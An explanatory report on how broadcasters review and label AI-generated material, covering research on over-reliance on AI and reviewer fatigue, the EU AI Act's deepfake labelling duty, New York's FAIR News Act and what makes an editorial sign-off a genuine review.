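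People can feel confident in an AI's answer even when it is wrong. The Reuters Institute describes three studies by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, with 1,372 participants in all. Participants adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and still became more confident. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI strategy at Czech Television, sees a similar risk in newsrooms. She told the institute that it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets" that would let a journalist check an AI summary.

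Some people redo the machine's work instead of relying on its verdict. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. This keeps their judgement independent but saves no time. When they discussed checking only some of the tests, they suggested those with extreme scores or unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse, but also those that were easy and enjoyable to grade. A newsroom that has people check only a sample should therefore choose the sample for them.

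### Whether people and AI do better together

The case for pairing a person with a detector assumes that each will catch the other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption on 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers.

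| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In a 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks where people chose between set options, as reviewers do when they pass or reject an item.

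When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments that used the same design for three tasks, two of which show this pattern clearly. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

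For broadcasters, how far to trust a model over a reviewer depends on the question. The best general-purpose models may already be better than an unaided person at telling whether a still image is fake, though researchers have mostly tested models and people on different pictures. If they are better, a reviewer who overrules one on a hunch may make the verdict less accurate. An editor who knows the town is probably still better than a model at judging whether the flood shot is fair to a shopkeeper, though the model's comments could be useful.

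A broadcaster that has promised human review cannot leave the decision to the AI, so it is often more relevant to compare a person working with AI to a person alone. Both analyses are encouraging by that measure. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. For example, a newsroom could have software check dates and label timings while a person judges fairness. But dividing the work may not have caused the better results, and only 171 of the 1,955 results in that analysis included a test of the AI alone.

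In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well people performed with it, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *Trusting the Tool* offers a possible reason for mixed results: explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. An explanation that points to an earlier copy of the photograph makes the answer easy to check.

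### The load on editors

Newsrooms often adopt AI to save time, but the checking then falls to editors who were already busy. The Reuters Institute's 2026 account of how newsrooms govern AI quotes the *Harvard Business Review*: "AI doesn't reduce work. It intensifies it." The magazine was describing organisations in general. The institute's own evidence comes from conversations with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics, and is more useful for understanding where the work goes than for measuring how much there is.

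Much of the review work goes to middle managers. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said they were already "super packed" with daily decisions and story quality before anyone asked them to oversee AI. Sannuta Raghu of Scroll said her colleagues now check AI-assisted work very closely, although they would previously have been comfortable publishing similar work.

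A newsroom may not notice the time its editors spend on review. In a survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, the most common measure of success with AI was efficiency, and 42% reported time saved. If a tool saves a reporter 20 minutes but adds 15 minutes of review for an editor, the newsroom saves only five minutes and has moved most of the work to the editor, who has less time to do it.

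### Breaks, rotation and limits on volume

The evidence for breaks is old and fairly strong, but it comes from laboratories. Even short pauses may be enough to limit the decline in vigilance. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, described in *The vigilance decrement*, people who were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes declined much less than people who worked straight through. A newsroom could reasonably limit continuous monitoring of live feeds to about half an hour, and let people who review separate files pause between them.

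The evidence for rotation is less direct. Moving someone from a live feed to a different job interrupts the watch, but Mackworth's participants recovered after a real rest, and switching to another screen of doubtful footage may not help as much. Rotation can also cause problems in breaking news, because the incoming reviewer may not know that colleagues have already matched a street or ruled out an account. It makes most sense for distressing footage, where it limits how much any one person has to watch.

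Scroll, a working newsroom, caps how much AI-assisted work its staff review. This is a sensible response to fatigue, but whether it has reduced errors is unknown.

### Judging before seeing the score

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had to commit to a decision first were less likely to over-rely on AI. That research and the example of the ScreenTrustCAD mammography trial both come from fields outside broadcasting.

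Judging first has limits. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* answered first, but some still switched to a wrong answer. The reviewer also cannot use the software to decide where to look, so each item takes longer. A newsroom might reserve the method for items where a fault would do the most harm.

Its other advantage is that it leaves a record. If the system stores the first and final judgements, a manager can later count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one, in cases where the correct answer became known. A high count would be a reason to show the score less prominently or not at all.

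Broadcasters could also run a proper trial, and *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) offers a useful design. The study divided 78 experienced video annotators into three equal groups. One worked without AI, one reviewed suggestions from a restrained system designed to avoid false alarms, and one reviewed suggestions from a zealous system designed to miss nothing. All three groups then worked without AI to test for lasting effects on how people worked alone.

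### Planted test items

Many countries require airports to plant fake threats in the baggage queue. Software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag, and tells screeners immediately if they have found a planted image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Airports use the system mainly for training and monitoring, but Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

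Students searched for rare letters, with extra displays mixed in that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. In one experiment, the share of real targets found rose from 68% to 76%, with no significant rise in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked earlier at shapes that resembled the targets in the extra displays, but did not inspect more of each display.

This explains the method's main weakness, which is that planting one kind of error may not help people find others. When the students searched for two letters and the researchers planted only one, the students got no better at finding the other. A newsroom that plants last year's fakes may likewise train people to look only for last year's flaws, such as garbled shop signs. It would need to plant false captions, missing labels and unfair edits as well as fabricated scenes, and replace these test items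 as generators improve.

Other experiments are less encouraging. Chen and Howe compared double screening with a single reader who also saw many planted targets. The planted targets raised the share of displays containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell displays with a target from those without did not convincingly improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. With only seven pairs of first readers in each experiment, they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

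Wolfe and colleagues had more success with short bursts in which targets were common. They had people search 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target. They interrupted this search with ten blocks of 40 bags, in which half the bags contained a target and people received feedback. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, although they again raised more false alarms. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen bags, so a newsroom would have to repeat it often.

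These results still compare well with the alternatives. Becker and colleagues report that enforced delays, displays shown in two halves, and live feedback on areas a person had not yet viewed did not eliminate the rare-target effect. The evidence on adding a second reader is mixed. In Wolfe's experiments, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, which is a reason not to rely on double review alone for rare faults.

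Broadcasters could adopt the use of planted faulty items from airports and laboratories, but the method takes time. In a queue of 240 items with two real faults, a newsroom would need to add about 24 planted ones to bring the share of faulty items up to 10%. At 12 minutes each, they would take nearly five hours of reviewers' time a day. The newsroom would also get an estimate of its miss rate, which ordinary approvals cannot provide. If reviewers passed six of the 24, managers would know there was a problem before viewers complained.

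The newsroom would also have to make sure no planted fake could air. Each would need an identifier that makes the transmission system block it, whatever the reviewer decides. On a breaking story, reviewers should learn that an item was planted as soon as they have judged it, before anyone passes it to a colleague as news.

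## Deciding whether and how to label generated material

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a generated item still has to decide whether the broadcaster must tell viewers that AI made it. This disclosure label can be a caption, an icon or a spoken line. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that make deepfakes with AI to disclose them. The duty also covers organisations outside the EU, including British broadcasters, if they direct or authorise distribution there or post the material on the open internet.

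The most detailed account of what the article means is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a disputed reading. Following them, a reviewer can work through five questions:

1. Did the broadcaster, or someone working under its control, use the AI?
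2. Is the result text, or is it pictures or sound?
3. Could some of the likely audience take it for real?
4. Does it belong to an obviously artistic or fictional work?
5. When, where and how often should the label appear?

Decisions about whether and how to label generated material differ across these three hypothetical examples. A news report about a flood includes a generated shot of a street under water. A documentary uses a clone of a dead politician's voice to read his letters. A science presenter walks through a mountain valley while an animated glacier shrinks behind her.

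### Who has to add the label

The duty falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally and decides how and why to use it. If a broadcaster's graphics desk generates the flooded street, the broadcaster is the deployer, even if a freelancer typed the prompt. Employees who operate the tool are not deployers.

A broadcaster that only airs a clip somebody else generated is not a deployer under the AI Act, and adding its own label does not make it one. The European Commission mentions both broadcasters and online platforms on this point. It strongly encourages them to preserve existing labels and help audiences recognise generated material, but the Act does not make them liable if they don't.

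This leaves a gap, because the Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. If a teenager generates a fake flood video for fun and a newsroom airs it as real, neither has broken Article 50(4). The newsroom has misled its viewers, and broadcasting rules on accuracy still apply. But the new labelling duty does not address errors like the Evin prison clip, where the newsrooms did not know there was anything to label.

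The deployer is harder to identify when a programme is commissioned. In the guidelines' closest example, a company that orders an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, a broadcaster that buys the finished documentary is not one either, and the duty falls on the producers who cloned the voice.

A broadcaster that discusses every proposed use of AI with its producers, and approves or refuses each one, has more influence over those decisions and might therefore count as a deployer. The guidelines do not rule this out, although it would be perverse for careful oversight to create a legal duty that a broadcaster could avoid by not asking how its producers use AI. The safest course is for the contract to name the party that adds the label and forbid the other from removing it.

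### The deepfake test

The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, so text does not count. The material must look or sound like an "existing" person, animal, object, place or event and be something that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

According to the European Commission, "existing" covers anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. The flooded street therefore meets this part of the test even if it matches no real town, while a dragon circling the town hall would not.

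Whether a shot falsely appears genuine depends on how realistic it is, what it conveys, where it runs and what its audience expects. The broadcaster's intentions do not matter. Authenticity concerns how the material was made, and truthfulness concerns whether its facts are right. Material that falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful can be a deepfake. For example, a politician's cloned voice reading letters he wrote himself can qualify, because viewers may believe they are hearing a recording of him.

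Under the guidelines, whether a cloned voice counts as a deepfake depends on whether anyone is deceived. The cloned voices of a newspaper's regular podcast presenters discussing the news count as a deepfake, but a cloned voice for a fictional character in an audiobook does not, as long as nobody is misled about who is narrating.

A broadcaster has to consider everyone it can reasonably expect to be watching, not just an average viewer. That includes children, elderly people and others who know little about AI, and material may count as a deepfake if it would seem genuine only to them. A national channel can expect almost anyone to be watching, unlike a company newsletter with its narrow readership. Since people in the detection experiments did little better than chance, a realistic street scene in a news bulletin will almost always count as a deepfake.

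The Commission includes the glacier among its examples of content that is not a deepfake, probably because viewers know that ice does not retreat a kilometre in ten seconds and so understand that they are watching an illustration. If the programme instead showed a photorealistic still of the valley captioned "1950", viewers would probably take it for an archive photograph, and it would need a label.

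Minor AI edits usually fall outside the definition too. The European Commission lists colour correction, noise reduction and removing a passer-by from the background. It is stricter about journalistic images, where substantial changes to the background may affect whether people believe the picture. The importance of an edit depends on the role of the altered detail. Erasing parked vehicles from a street portrait changes little, but in the fire-hazard photograph that Yu and colleagues collected, the missing vehicles were central to the story.

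### Art, fiction and documentaries

A lighter rule applies when a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A film with a digitally de-aged actor might carry a notice in its opening credits instead of an icon over the actor's face.

Some generated material in drama needs no label. The European Commission does not regard a film as a deepfake merely because real actors perform in front of a generated background. A generated scene of a flooded street could therefore run unlabelled behind actors in a drama but need a label in a news report.

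The audience must be able to recognise the work as artistic or fictional, and when a deepfake is both creative and informative, its informative character prevails. The documentary's director made many creative choices, but the film informs viewers of what a real politician thought, so it usually needs the standard label. Under the guidelines, a documentary can still qualify as evidently creative in particular situations, perhaps when it shows an openly imaginary conversation between the politician and his younger self.

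Labelling a cloned voice is useful even though documentary makers have long used actors to read letters, often with no caption. An actor's voice gives viewers a clue that they are hearing a performance, and a label supplies that information when a good clone removes the clue.

| Question | Flooded street in the news | Cloned voice in a documentary | Glacier behind a presenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the AI? | The broadcaster | The production company, perhaps jointly with the broadcaster | The broadcaster |
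| Could some viewers take it for real? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the work obviously artistic or fictional? | No | Not usually, because it informs | Does not matter |
| Does Article 50(4) require a label? | Yes | Yes, usually the standard one | No |

### Why human review cannot replace a label on footage

AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest also needs a label under Article 50(4), unless a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Munch notes that media companies that sign the EU's code of practice can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for this exemption.

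No such exception exists for deepfakes. The only full exemption is for uses authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Even if editors check the flooded street against photographs and witnesses' accounts, the broadcaster must still label it. A reviewer can therefore pass a deepfake that the broadcaster made itself only with a label.

If AI translates a foreign-language interview into text for a broadcaster's website and an editor checks the translation, the text needs no label. If AI reads the same translation aloud in a clone of the interviewee's voice, the result will probably be a deepfake and need a label, however carefully the editor checked the words.

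There is a reasonable case for treating generated text and generated footage differently. An editor who checks a generated summary against a council's minutes can vouch for its claims, and readers lose little by not knowing that AI drafted it. A generated shot of a flood, even after checking, still shows a moment that no camera recorded, and viewers tend to treat footage as a record. The argument is weaker for some kinds of text, such as quotations, because readers also treat them as a record and an editor can miss one that AI has invented.

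### When the label appears

Viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools, no later than their first exposure to the deepfake. Provenance metadata hidden in the file is therefore not enough. The rule applies to each viewer separately. The European Commission expects broadcasters to give further notices, where possible, if they can foresee that some people will join late.

Organisations can choose to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which describes itself as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act without adding obligations to it. The code includes a free, optional icon with the letters "AI" in three variants. One adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and the third leaves room for the broadcaster's own wording or an interactive layer. In tests across several EU countries, people found the versions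 with a word easier to notice and understand.

Under the code, a video label appears at the start, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after every advertising break. Signatories place it where no other graphic will cover it, such as the top right corner, and make it part of the picture where they can. They are encouraged to keep the label on screen for as long as the deepfake lasts.

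An icon that stays on screen throughout the shot is by far the simplest way to label the flooded street. It reaches everyone who sees the shot, and stays with the clip if somebody copies it to social media. The shot lasts a few seconds, so a notice at the start of the bulletin would mean nothing to viewers by the time the shot appeared. The label also has to be part of the approved master.

Radio has no corner of the screen to use. The code calls for a short spoken notice at the beginning, in plain language, with reminders during long or live programmes. How often to repeat it depends on how long people listen. If notices come every *T* minutes and a listener tunes in at a random moment for *t* minutes, where *t* is shorter than *T*, the chance of missing them all is

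1 − t/T

Someone who listens for ten minutes has a 67% chance of missing a notice broadcast every 30 minutes and a 33% chance of missing one broadcast every 15 minutes. A notice every ten minutes would reach nearly all such listeners, but it would interrupt the programme six times an hour. A producer who finds that many interruptions unacceptable has a good reason to use a human voice instead.

The lighter rule for art and fiction allows a notice in programme notes or credits. End credits are a risky choice, even though the code mentions them, because the label is still due by the first exposure.

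Broadcasters do not have to go back and label deepfakes they generated before 2 August 2026, although the Commission encourages them to label any they reuse. Recording the generation date when a producer submits a shot is therefore useful, since that date may determine whether a repeat in 2028 needs a label.

### Two hosts who did not exist

Channel 4's October 2025 *Dispatches* episode, *Will AI Take My Job?*, revealed only at the end that its presenter was synthetic. The EU rules would have required a label when she first appeared, because a realistic synthetic person can be a deepfake even if she resembles nobody in particular, and a current affairs programme is informative. The British programme aired before the duty began and broke no EU rule.

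The delay had a journalistic purpose. Viewers who had accepted the presenter as real learned from their own mistake how convincing an AI presenter could be, and an early caption would have prevented this. But anyone who switched off before the end missed the disclosure. Louisa Compton, the channel's head of news and current affairs, said that Channel 4 would not make a habit of using AI presenters.

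The Sydney station CADA did not tell listeners that one of its hosts was AI-generated. From late 2024, it broadcast a weekday music programme hosted by "Thy", a synthetic voice that the station's owner, ARN, had modelled on an employee's. The programme ran for about six months before the journalist Stephanie Coombes asked publicly who Thy was and the story reached the national press in April 2025. Australia had no specific rule requiring broadcasters to disclose AI hosts.

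A host who introduces songs makes few factual claims, so accuracy rules would hardly have helped CADA's listeners, who didn't know that no person was talking to them. The EU test covers this kind of deception because a voice can falsely appear authentic even when everything said is true.

### New York drops review and keeps the label

When two Democratic New York legislators, Patricia Fahy and Nily Rozic, promoted their FAIR News Act in February 2026, the bill would have required news organisations to label AI-generated content and have a person review it before publication, according to PYMNTS's *NY Bill Would Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Material in News Stories* (2026). The legislature later dropped the review requirement and kept the labels.

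The first two versions of the bill on the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) page had sections on oversight of AI systems and workplace protections, but the final version has neither. FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* records that the Senate passed the final version on 4 June 2026 and the Assembly passed it a day later.

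The final bill requires a label on news content that AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created", if people in New York can access it. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, objects that "substantial" could mean almost anything. In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), she asks whether polishing grammar would be acceptable but using AI for research would not. The EU's test for footage also requires judgement, but it depends on whether the audience could be deceived, which an editor can assess by looking at the item. Under New York's test, the editor has to assess how much of the work AI did, and can do so only with a good record of how the item was made.

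Content eligible for copyright registration needs no label, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). This exception could cover a lot of content. American copyright protects only work with a human author, so a shot generated from a short prompt would normally need a label, while an article that a journalist had heavily rewritten might not.

Human work could thus remove the duty to label in New York as well, but there the work would have to be copyrightable, whereas the EU's exception depends on review. An editor who checks every fact in a generated article and changes nothing has reviewed it in the EU's sense but has created nothing to copyright. If the editor instead rewrote it creatively without checking any facts, it might not need a label in New York. For footage, the result may depend on whether the exception is applied to the generated shot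 alone or to the whole report, including its human script and editing. If it is applied to the whole report, the flooded street could air without a label.

Supporters want the law because newsrooms can ignore or change their own AI guidelines whenever they like. Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, made that argument to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press replied that a compulsory label makes news organisations adopt the government's preferred message, which may violate the First Amendment. He also worries that courts could order a newsroom to stop publishing unlabelled material. The state's broadcasters' association and other industry groups opposed the bill.

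Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill, and as of early December she had apparently done neither. It would take effect 60 days after she signs. Her recent decisions have been mixed. She has approved labels for synthetic performers in advertisements, but on 20 November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she called that bill's approach "inflexible" and warned of constitutional problems.

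One of her objections was that the vetoed bill would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. That objection is weaker against the FAIR News Act, which is limited to news. The free-speech objection may be stronger, because the law would impose requirements on what journalists publish.

China and California make technology companies responsible for more of the labelling. Under China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, AI services have to put noticeable labels on many kinds of generated material and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Online platforms have to check for the hidden labels, and users have to declare generated material when they post it. California's AI Transparency Act requires the companies behind large generative systems to embed a hidden disclosure and offer users a visible one. A shared technical system suits material that many people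 handle, but an editor is still needed to judge whether a particular audience will understand that a generated glacier is an illustration.

### What labels do to belief

A good label would make people doubt only false material, but most labels that researchers have tested also make people doubt accurate material. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans, comparing several labels on social media posts. All the labels reduced belief in the posts' claims. Labels that only described how the content was made had little effect on whether people said they would engage with a post, while warnings that the content might mislead had a larger effect.

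In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU true and false claims, accompanied by generated or human-made images. AI labels reduced the credibility of false claims, as intended, but also of true ones. An accurate flood reconstruction may therefore lose some credibility when a broadcaster labels it as AI-generated.

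The same experiment found that labelling some items can make unlabelled ones seem more credible than they should. When some images carried AI labels, people found false claims more believable if they came with human-made images. Those images were correctly left unlabelled, but people seem to have treated the missing label as a sign that the claim was true. If a newsroom presented genuine footage of an old flood as last night's, its careful labelling of generated shots could make viewers more likely to believe the error.

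A missing label is also poor evidence that a shot is real if the broadcaster fails to label some of its generated material. Let *g* be the share of shots that are generated and *L* the share of those that carry a label. The chance that an unlabelled shot is generated is

g(1 − L) ÷ (1 − gL)

If a fifth of a programme's shots are generated and the broadcaster labels 90% of them, an unlabelled shot has a 2.4% chance of being generated. If the broadcaster labels only half, the chance is 11%. Viewers who assume 90% are labelled when only half are would underestimate this chance more than fourfold. A broadcaster that starts labelling therefore needs to find nearly all of its generated material, including shots that producers have not declared.

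Labels may also do little to make material less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Most participants believed the labels about who wrote the messages, but the messages were about as persuasive whether the label named AI, it named a human expert, or there was no label. That may be reasonable, since a good argument does not depend on who makes it, but footage is different because it persuades by seeming to show what happened.

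In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some were told beforehand that the video was fake, but many of them still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt, including people who had believed the warning.

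Better wording might limit how much a label reduces trust in accurate material. In *Or They Could Just Not Use It?* (2025), Toff and Simon found that Americans trusted news less when a label attributed it to AI, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or fair. Listing each article's sources largely removed this loss of trust. The articles were text, so the result may not carry over to television, but it suggests that a broadcaster could add a caption such as "AI reconstruction based on residents' photographs" beside the EU icon instead of showing the icon alone.

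A label cannot make an unfair scene fair, however it is worded. If a generated shot of a flood is unfair to a recognisable shopkeeper, some viewers will probably still believe what it shows after reading that AI made it. The reviewer should have the shopfront removed from the shot before deciding where to put the label.

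## What makes a sign-off a real review

The producer has lowered the water in her flood shot, removed the shopfront and added a label, but the shot still needs a sign-off. A sign-off is a named person's recorded decision that a given version of an item may air. It takes one click, whether that person spent half an hour comparing the shot with photographs or only glanced at a thumbnail.

A sign-off means little unless the reviewer knows the subject, has time to examine the item, can see the material behind it, and has the authority to change or stop it. If the item is an AI-generated shot of a flooded town based on residents' photographs, an editor who has never visited the town may not notice that the church is on the wrong side of the street. Without the photographs, an editor can judge only whether the flood looks plausible, and AI generators are good at producing plausible floods. A junior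 researcher with the photographs and enough time may find the error but, without any authority, may be unable to keep the shot off the air.

Lack of time is the easiest problem to spot from outside. Suppose a programme editor has two hours in a shift to sign off 40 items. That leaves three minutes per item, a quarter of the average review time in the queueing example. The editor may still decide well if somebody else has examined each item and written down what they found. Without those notes, the editor is mostly trusting that the producer got it right.

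### The EU's definition

The fullest official account of human review is in paragraphs 133 to 140 of the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, in the text approved in July 2026. It governs text only, and defines the three terms in the labelling exception for reviewed text:

- **Human review** is a deliberate examination of the substance of the text by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. They must at least check the facts.
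- **Editorial control** is control that a responsible editor or editorial body exercises in practice. It includes the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, such as a factual error or an untrustworthy source.
- **Editorial responsibility** means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including for the review. It can lie with an individual, an editorial board or a company, whose contact details should be easy to find.

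The last definition is close to the one in European media law, but the Commission treats it as a separate concept that can apply outside the media. For example, a research centre can hold editorial responsibility for its blog, and a civil protection agency can hold it for its storm warnings.

The guidelines also list checks that don't count as real review. A spell-check doesn't test whether the claims are true. Automated review involves no person, however accurate the software is. An editorial policy describes what staff should do but doesn't show that they did it. Cursory approval comes closest, since a person with authority has made a decision, but that person has not engaged with the substance.

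One of the Commission's examples combines several of these failings. An AI system writes articles, another reviews and edits them, and a human editor gives them only a superficial grammar check before publication, so no person verifies that they are true.

The exception requires editorial responsibility and either review or control. In many newsrooms this choice makes no difference, because the editor who checks an article can also stop it. It matters more where different people do these jobs, as at Channel 4, where lawyers advise and commissioning editors decide. A knowledgeable reviewer could meet the definition of review even if nobody has to act on their objections. A broadcaster that wants its sign-offs to catch faults should therefore ask for both knowledge and authority, and make sure that the person with authority hears what the reviewer found.

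The guidelines set no minimum review time and do not expressly require reviewers to see the source material, although it is hard to check facts without both enough time and the source material.

### Changes after approval

An editor's approval covers only the text the editor read. Under the guidelines, text that AI modifies, supplements or reformulates after sign-off counts as AI-generated again, and any substantive change of this kind voids the exception.

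Suppose an editor checks a web article about the flood, and a colleague then asks a chatbot to cut it to 60 words for the news app. The article listed one resident as missing, but the summary lists one resident as dead. The editor's review of the article doesn't cover the summary, so someone has to review the summary too, or the broadcaster has to label it. The same applies when a journalist wrote the original without AI. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision needs a label unless someone has reviewed the summary itself.

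The guidelines do not define "substantive". Removing a double space presumably does not count. A sensible working test is whether a change could make a true statement false, which would cover changes to numbers, names, quotations and most headlines.

The rule applies only to changes made by AI. If a sub-editor retypes the headline and gets the death toll wrong, the duty to label does not return, although the error is just as bad for readers. Locking the approved version protects against both AI and human changes.

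### Applying the definition to footage

Reviewing a flood shot to this standard does not exempt it from a label, but the standard still helps to judge whether the reviewer has done the job. Confirming that a clip has the right length, resolution and label is the visual equivalent of a spell-check. A low detector score is an automated review. Watching the clip once and finding nothing odd is cursory approval, especially since people are poor at spotting fakes by eye.

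The substance of a picture is harder to check than that of a sentence. A reviewer can check each of the few claims in "Water reached the church steps on Tuesday night." A twelve-second generated shot of the same scene contains many more, none of them written down: how deep the water was, how fast it moved, whether the street lights were on, whether cars were floating and whether anybody was still in the street. The generator supplied most of these details because the prompt did not mention them.

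The reviewer could start by listing what a viewer would conclude from the shot, then check each item against the evidence. Some details will have no evidence either way. If nobody knows whether there were cars in the street, the producer can take them out. The exact pattern of the ripples can stay, because no viewer will rely on it.

One person usually can't do all of this, but the Commission's definition allows for several reviewers. A picture editor can compare the buildings with photographs while a local reporter asks residents about the lights. Reviewers should also do more than check facts, which is the definition's minimum, because an accurate shot can still be unfair to somebody in it.

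The rule on later changes also works well here. Before a shot airs, somebody may use AI to sharpen or enlarge it, fill in the edges of the frame or cut a vertical version for phones. Enlarging may add letters to a shop sign that weren't in the approved version, and a vertical crop may cut off a label in the top right corner. A reviewer can play the approved and altered versions side by side and repeat the full review only if a detail on the list has changed.

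### What media companies have to prove

Early drafts of the EU's code of practice would have made newsrooms document their reviews. The first draft, published in December 2025, required an organisation that relied on the exception for text to keep logs naming the human reviewer and the date of approval, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *EU AI Act* (2025). Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content* adds that the organisation had to describe the review and identify the final approved version. Without these records, it would have had to label the text.

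The Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists warned in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026) that the requirements would be difficult to implement and would create problems for constitutionally protected freedoms. The second draft, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, asked for "minimal documentation" that a review had taken place and let media companies use their existing processes to show it.

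The final version, published in June, goes further and lets media companies rely on the exception by applying their existing procedures if they already work under editorial standards and some form of regulation, including self-regulation. Other signatories need a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and measures used for the review. The European Commission's text of the code does not require even these signatories to document individual reviews.

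The unions had a reasonable point, because notes on how an editor checked a sensitive story could help the authorities identify a confidential source. A government that can inspect such notes also has some power over the newsroom. Under the code, this commitment must not affect media freedom or the protection of sources.

The paragraph of the Commission's guidelines that defines human review excludes cursory approval, but it also leaves existing media procedures untouched. That allowance could excuse a purely formal approval if, for example, a broadcaster's existing procedure is for a duty editor to tick a box beside each AI-written article. The best reading is probably that an existing procedure qualifies if somebody really examines the text. A broadcaster could read it more generously, though, and without records an outsider would struggle to tell whether its editors had checked the facts.

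The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, but signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Broadcasters made a similar appeal over generated footage. The EBU (2026), which represents Europe's public service media, asked for labelling standards that account for the strict editorial standards and human responsibility its members already work under. The duty to label generated footage remained. A broadcaster that takes this argument seriously has good reason to keep records of its reviews, since these records would show that the standards it cites make a difference.

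### Who may approve at three broadcasters

Broadcasters' rules differ on who has to look at AI-generated material and who can approve it. At the BBC, a steering group oversees the use of AI, while "AI representatives" in different teams advise on individual cases, according to Broadcast's *The BBC has set out new rules for applying AI to shows*. The British news channel GB News set out its rule in its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024), and New Zealand's state-owned broadcaster, TVNZ, published more detailed rules in its *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Guidance*.

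| | Who examines the material | Who approves | Who advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Journalists, for AI translations and match commentaries | An editor; commissioners discuss producers' plans | AI representatives and editorial policy staff |
| GB News | Editors oversee it | Senior staff | Not specified |
| TVNZ news | A journalist verifies it and a senior editor reviews it | A manager approves the use of AI | The AI Centre of Excellence vets the use |

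GB News has the simplest rule, which is that AI-generated editorial content airs only when "fully approved by senior staff". This gives the decision to people with the power to refuse, but the policy does not specify what they must check or how well they must know the subject. It also covers AI-generated sports bulletins read in a synthetic voice on the company's radio station. If those aired every hour, senior staff would have 24 a day to approve and would be tempted to approve them without listening. Checking the scores against an official results service would help more than requiring a more senior approver.

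TVNZ separates permission to use a tool from review of what the tool produces, two things that are often confused. A manager who approved a translation program in March has not read the translation that airs in November. Staff must treat AI output as unverified until a person has validated it, and they don't use AI-generated material if they have any doubt about it. A reviewer who is unsure when the programme is about to start therefore already knows to leave the material out.

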